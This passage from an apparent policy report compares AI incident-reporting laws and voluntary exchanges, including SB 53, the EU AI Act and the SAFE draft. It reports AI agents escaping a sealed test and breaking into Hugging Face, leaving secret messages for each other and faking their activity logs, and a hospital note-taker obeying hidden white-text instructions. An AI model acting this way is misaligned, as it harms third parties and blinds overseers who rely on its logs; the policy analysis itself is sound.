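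| Arrangement | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Do other organisations get the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records requests | Only through an anonymised yearly summary |
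| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Suppliers | A serious incident | 15 days, less for the worst cases | National authorities | The same | Not routinely |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days | The EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team | Authorities can limit who sees a report | Users of the product do |
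| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | The member's own choice | None | Other members | Only for listed safety uses | Other members do |
| MITRE's scheme | Any organisation | The organisation's own choice | None | MITRE | MITRE removes names | Contributors do |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Break-ins and leaks by AI agents, and some near misses | Four business days | The exchange | Confidential at first | Yes, through published reports and guidance |
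| Gold Eagle | Volunteers | A software bug found with AI | None | US government agencies | Depends on the 2015 Act and any contract | The software's maker does, then its users |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train frontier models, roughly the models that take the most computing power to train. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in exactly the same way. Four kinds of event qualify:

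- Somebody steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

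The white text in the hospital case probably fits none of these, even if a patient dies. Nobody has accessed or altered the model's weights, and the company that sells the note-taker didn't train the model it uses.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's law is the first in the country to require outside safety auditors (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

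### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category, on deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, examine its wording and find that the breach might meet each condition, but it is far from clear that it meets them all.

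The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got past its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means they could find, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well the agents could hack a target in a sealed environment, not to bring out deception. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. A break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths, and almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm a little.

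KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording they quote supports them, because it excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's summary of the law also leaves out the category on deception, the only one in dispute.

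On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither, as quoted, explained which condition the breach failed to meet.

In late August, after the state had rejected the case for reporting, METR said that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthened the case, because faking a log looks very much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. It is still debatable whether the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and falsify records are more worrying than one agent that takes a shortcut, but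 the law doesn't define how much more risk is "material".

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company can't tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether an agent deceived anyone, or whether the public faces more risk. Finding that out may take the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They would instead require companies to report anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety measures.

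A wider reporting trigger has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It would leave near misses to voluntary exchanges. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in a narrow definition, but the concern is fair. Arnold and Llerena reply that the state laws require very little, so legislators could widen the trigger without adding much burden and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding reports.

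Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, so he had reason to present the veto as a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), even though it had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

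### Where a Californian report goes

Under the statute's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, a developer reports a qualifying incident on a state form, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to include logs, the cause or the fix. It may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

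The Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general can then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list does not include AI developers, software suppliers or hospitals. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. None of the companies publicly cited trade secrets for their silence in 2026, but the law makes them a reason to limit who sees a report.

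From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Few companies train frontier models, and almost any useful detail could identify one of them, so the report may contain little more than a count of incidents.

Even the count may be unreliable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in reputation and lawsuits, Laube and Böhme's formula gives the chance of an audit that would make reporting the cheaper option:

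20 / (20 + 1) ≈ 95%

California's SB 53 requires no outside audits, but it provides for reports from developers' employees, which gives the state one other way to learn of hidden incidents. These reports could help when a team hides an incident from its own managers. Illinois's auditors could make companies there less likely to hide incidents, though an auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety plan won't necessarily search its logs for incidents.

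### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties, one of which has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. They must report serious incidents and possible responses to the AI Office and national authorities without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so a case like Hugging Face may fit more easily under the European rules than the Californian ones.

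The second duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as some medical products. Suppliers will have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. A hospital that uses such a system will have to tell the supplier, which would close one gap in reporting from ward to supplier. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An AI tool that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

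Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep what they learn, including trade secrets, confidential. They can still warn the public about a dangerous product, but there is no system for passing each report on to other suppliers. Arnold and Llerena point to an exception in Article 78(5), which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under a suitable agreement. American officials might then learn about an incident that no US law had required the developer to report to them. A company would benefit only if its government passed the warning on.

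The Cyber Resilience Act does more for other users. Its reporting duty has been binding since 11 September 2026 and covers products with digital elements that are already on the EU market, according to Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after 14 days. Each goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and how they can protect themselves.

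If the note-taker falls under the Act, this is close to what the other hospitals need. Once the supplier knew that the clinic had used white type to change a note, it would have to report the vulnerability and tell its customers. With no patch available, it might advise them to switch off letter imports. But the duty wouldn't apply if a doctor found the flaw before anyone had exploited it, or if the note-taker had left out the drug reaction by mistake. The Act also excludes some products that run only as online services, and the supplier has no duty to warn the customers of a rival whose product follows the same hidden instructions.

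The EU's reporting website opened without a way to file voluntary reports, as *Policy Pulse* also notes, so on the first day a supplier could not have used it to report a near miss.

### Exchanges that already exist

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share safety information with each other. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists what they may exchange: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as a particular group of attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

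The agreement fits the incentives described in the economic models fairly well. Six companies that know each other can notice if one never contributes, and the Forum wrote the rules to deal with antitrust and intellectual property concerns. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. However, the prompt injection competitions suggest that the developer of the most robust model still has the most to give and the least to gain.

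It is hard to tell how well the exchange works. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but doesn't say how many reports were shared or give an example. All four developers involved in the incidents at Irregular are members, yet the warning that reached OpenAI, Meta and Google came from Irregular. Members may also have talked in private. The agreement might not have helped much anyway, because its categories describe weaknesses and capabilities of models, and the fault was an open internet connection in a third party's test environment.

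MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, opened a broader exchange in October 2024. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, an organisation that submits an incident joins a group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. This is the contributors-only rule from the ten-firm game, and it has the same advantages and problems.

MITRE made few fields compulsory so that reporting would be easier, but this also makes it easier to gain access to the exchange with a poor report.

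In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. It is unclear how far the department has got. A year later, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, was still arguing for a centre where the government and AI companies could pool information about threats, and named several think tanks with similar proposals. She is mainly concerned that hostile states or terrorists will misuse powerful models, and that the relevant intelligence is secret. A centre for that purpose could be valuable, but it would have little reason to deal with referral letters.

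### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed plan for sharing AI incidents came from companies. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system does any of the following:

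- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

Members would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and would have at most 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A confidential report to SAFE would follow within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

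The draft covers the incidents of that summer. Under its terms, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member would have to report an incident even if its agent had believed the target was simulated, as the agent did in some of Anthropic's cases. Google learned of its incident in late July. Had it been a SAFE member under these rules, it would have reported to the exchange by early August and published the basic facts by about the end of the month. Instead, the public learned of the incident from a newspaper on 18 September. But the words "where appropriate" allow exceptions, and Google did not think that disclosure was warranted.

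The table applies the deadlines to the earlier example of fifty hospitals that use the same flawed system. It assumes that the first hospital notices its incident at once, that the lesson goes out on the last permitted day, and that every hospital acts on it.

| When the other hospitals learn of the flaw | Delay | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE passes on the confidential report immediately | Six days, including a weekend | 2.0 |
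| SAFE member publishes a preliminary report | 30 days | 5.7 |
| SAFE member publishes its update on repairs | 90 days | 13.7 |
| A yearly summary like California's | Up to 12 months | 35.2 |

So SAFE would prevent far more repeats if it passed on a warning as soon as it received the confidential report than if it waited for publication. The draft provides for alerts to affected organisations, which obviously include a hospital that a faulty agent has already broken into. But a hospital that runs the same agent needs the warning just as much, so it matters whether it counts as affected too.

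SAFE would also analyse incidents for recurring failures. It could publish ready-made tests, detection rules and recommended settings, which an IT department can use more easily than a description of an incident. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails doesn't make the news (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

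SAFE's plan is stronger than its members' incentives to follow it. It offers them no legal protection, and Axios reports that the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing. An Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback", but supporting a draft is easy, and members' willingness to share will be tested when one of them has to describe a break-in that its own agent committed. Because SAFE would publish its guidance, outsiders such as hospitals could benefit without reporting anything, which removes one reason to join.

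OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so SAFE would not have bound the two companies whose agents had caused the best-known incidents. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft were members. It is unclear whether the alliance has adopted a final version of SAFE since the consultation, or whether OpenAI or Anthropic has joined.

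### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle handles vulnerabilities that people find in software with the help of AI, not failures of AI systems themselves. President Trump ordered it in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it together, and that companies take part voluntarily.

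The system checks whether reports are valid and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure with software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* points out that companies must still report actual incidents through other channels.

There is work for Gold Eagle to do. *Policy Pulse* reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found only one of five vulnerabilities identified by Anthropic's Mythos model to be valid. The sample is tiny, but somebody had to check the other four. Removing duplicates saves the people who receive reports from checking the same bug twice, but by then the second finder has already spent time finding it. Gold Eagle could save that time too if it managed another of its tasks,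 coordinating who scans which software, because two teams could then avoid searching the same program.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the government had not explained which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

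Gold Eagle might catch an ordinary bug in the hospital's code for importing letters, but it would not be the place to report that the model follows instructions written in white text.

### Which failures would still stay hidden?

The table shows how far each arrangement deals with undetected, withheld and unusable information, assuming that people follow its rules.

| Arrangement | Failures nobody noticed | Failures somebody withheld | Reports others can't use |
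|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Little help | Covers very few events | Not solved |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them | Covers serious harm | Not solved |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Little help | Covers flaws under attack | Mostly solved for that product's users |
| Frontier Model Forum | A member can search for what another found | Members decide | Probably solved for members |
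| MITRE's scheme | Contributors can do the same | Contributors decide | Depends on the detail left after anonymising |
| SAFE (draft) | Kept logs make later searches possible | Covers members' agents | Solved on paper |
| Gold Eagle | Finds ordinary bugs | Volunteers decide | Solved when a patch exists |

The reporting laws do least about failures that nobody has noticed. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so the 15 days for Anthropic's April break-in would have started in July. A developer that never searches its logs doesn't have to report the incidents it would have found there. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger with risk assessments. If a company must report the results of its risk assessments but can decide how thorough they are, it has a reason to do them poorly, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for assessments.

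Public disclosure helped more with detection in 2026 than any of these duties. News of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its logs, and a confidential report to California would not have.

### Cost, thin reports, leaks and exclusion

Companies object that reporting takes staff away from the emergency. The Frontier Model Forum adds that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain the cause before they know it. Legislators can address this by asking for a brief notice first and the analysis later, as the Cyber Resilience Act and the SAFE draft do. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same for cases where a full report would interfere with repairs. Duplicate rules are a more serious burden for a company that has to report to three states and the EU. SB 53 partly addresses this, since California may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule,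 but no such rule exists yet.

Companies will limit what they say in an exchange such as the Forum if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. A developer that learns from a competitor's warning that its own agents have escaped has now discovered the incident, and the 15 days it has to report the incident begin. It might therefore prefer not to hear the warning. One solution might be to reduce penalties for a company that finds an old incident by following up a warning and reports it promptly. Weakening the duty to report would be a poor solution, since the incident is real.

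A second complaint is that the reports contain too little information. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know about the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. California's form has no questions about any of this. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to decide what reports must contain and to investigate.

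A report with little detail can still be useful if it reaches other companies quickly. OpenAI's first announcement left most of those questions open, but competitors could still learn from it what to look for. "Our agents got out of a sealed test and attacked a real company" is enough to start a search. Repairs need more detail, which can follow weeks later. A report is least useful when it both lacks detail and stays in a government office, which is roughly the system California has.

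Reports can also leak. A collection of unpatched AI flaws would be valuable to criminals, and the evidence SAFE wants members to keep includes credentials and, in a hospital, would include patients' records. California exempts reports from public-records requests and limits access to the reports on internal use to staff who need them. These precautions are sensible, but secrecy rules that protect a report also stop other organisations from learning from it. An exchange can avoid much of this conflict by leaving the logs with the organisation that had the incident and circulating only the symptom, the conditions and the workaround.

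Small organisations have the most to lose from closed exchanges. A hospital can't join the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, and the nine uses the Forum permits for shared information don't include warning a member's customers. A hospital can still benefit if a developer uses what it learns from the exchange to improve its model, and the Forum plans to distribute safety tools more widely. SAFE invites operators of critical infrastructure, so a hospital could join, but a clinic with no security staff would struggle to write a report in four business days. California offers its public bodies free membership of an existing ISAC for state and local government, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Presumably a county hospital could use this offer but a private one could not. That ISAC also deals with cyber threats in general.

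An exchange could warn everyone and still reward contributors by sending the symptom and workaround to any hospital that asks, while reserving the technical analysis for organisations that file their own reports. In the white-type case, every hospital could then switch off letter imports the same day, and suppliers that had contributed would also learn which two filters don't work.
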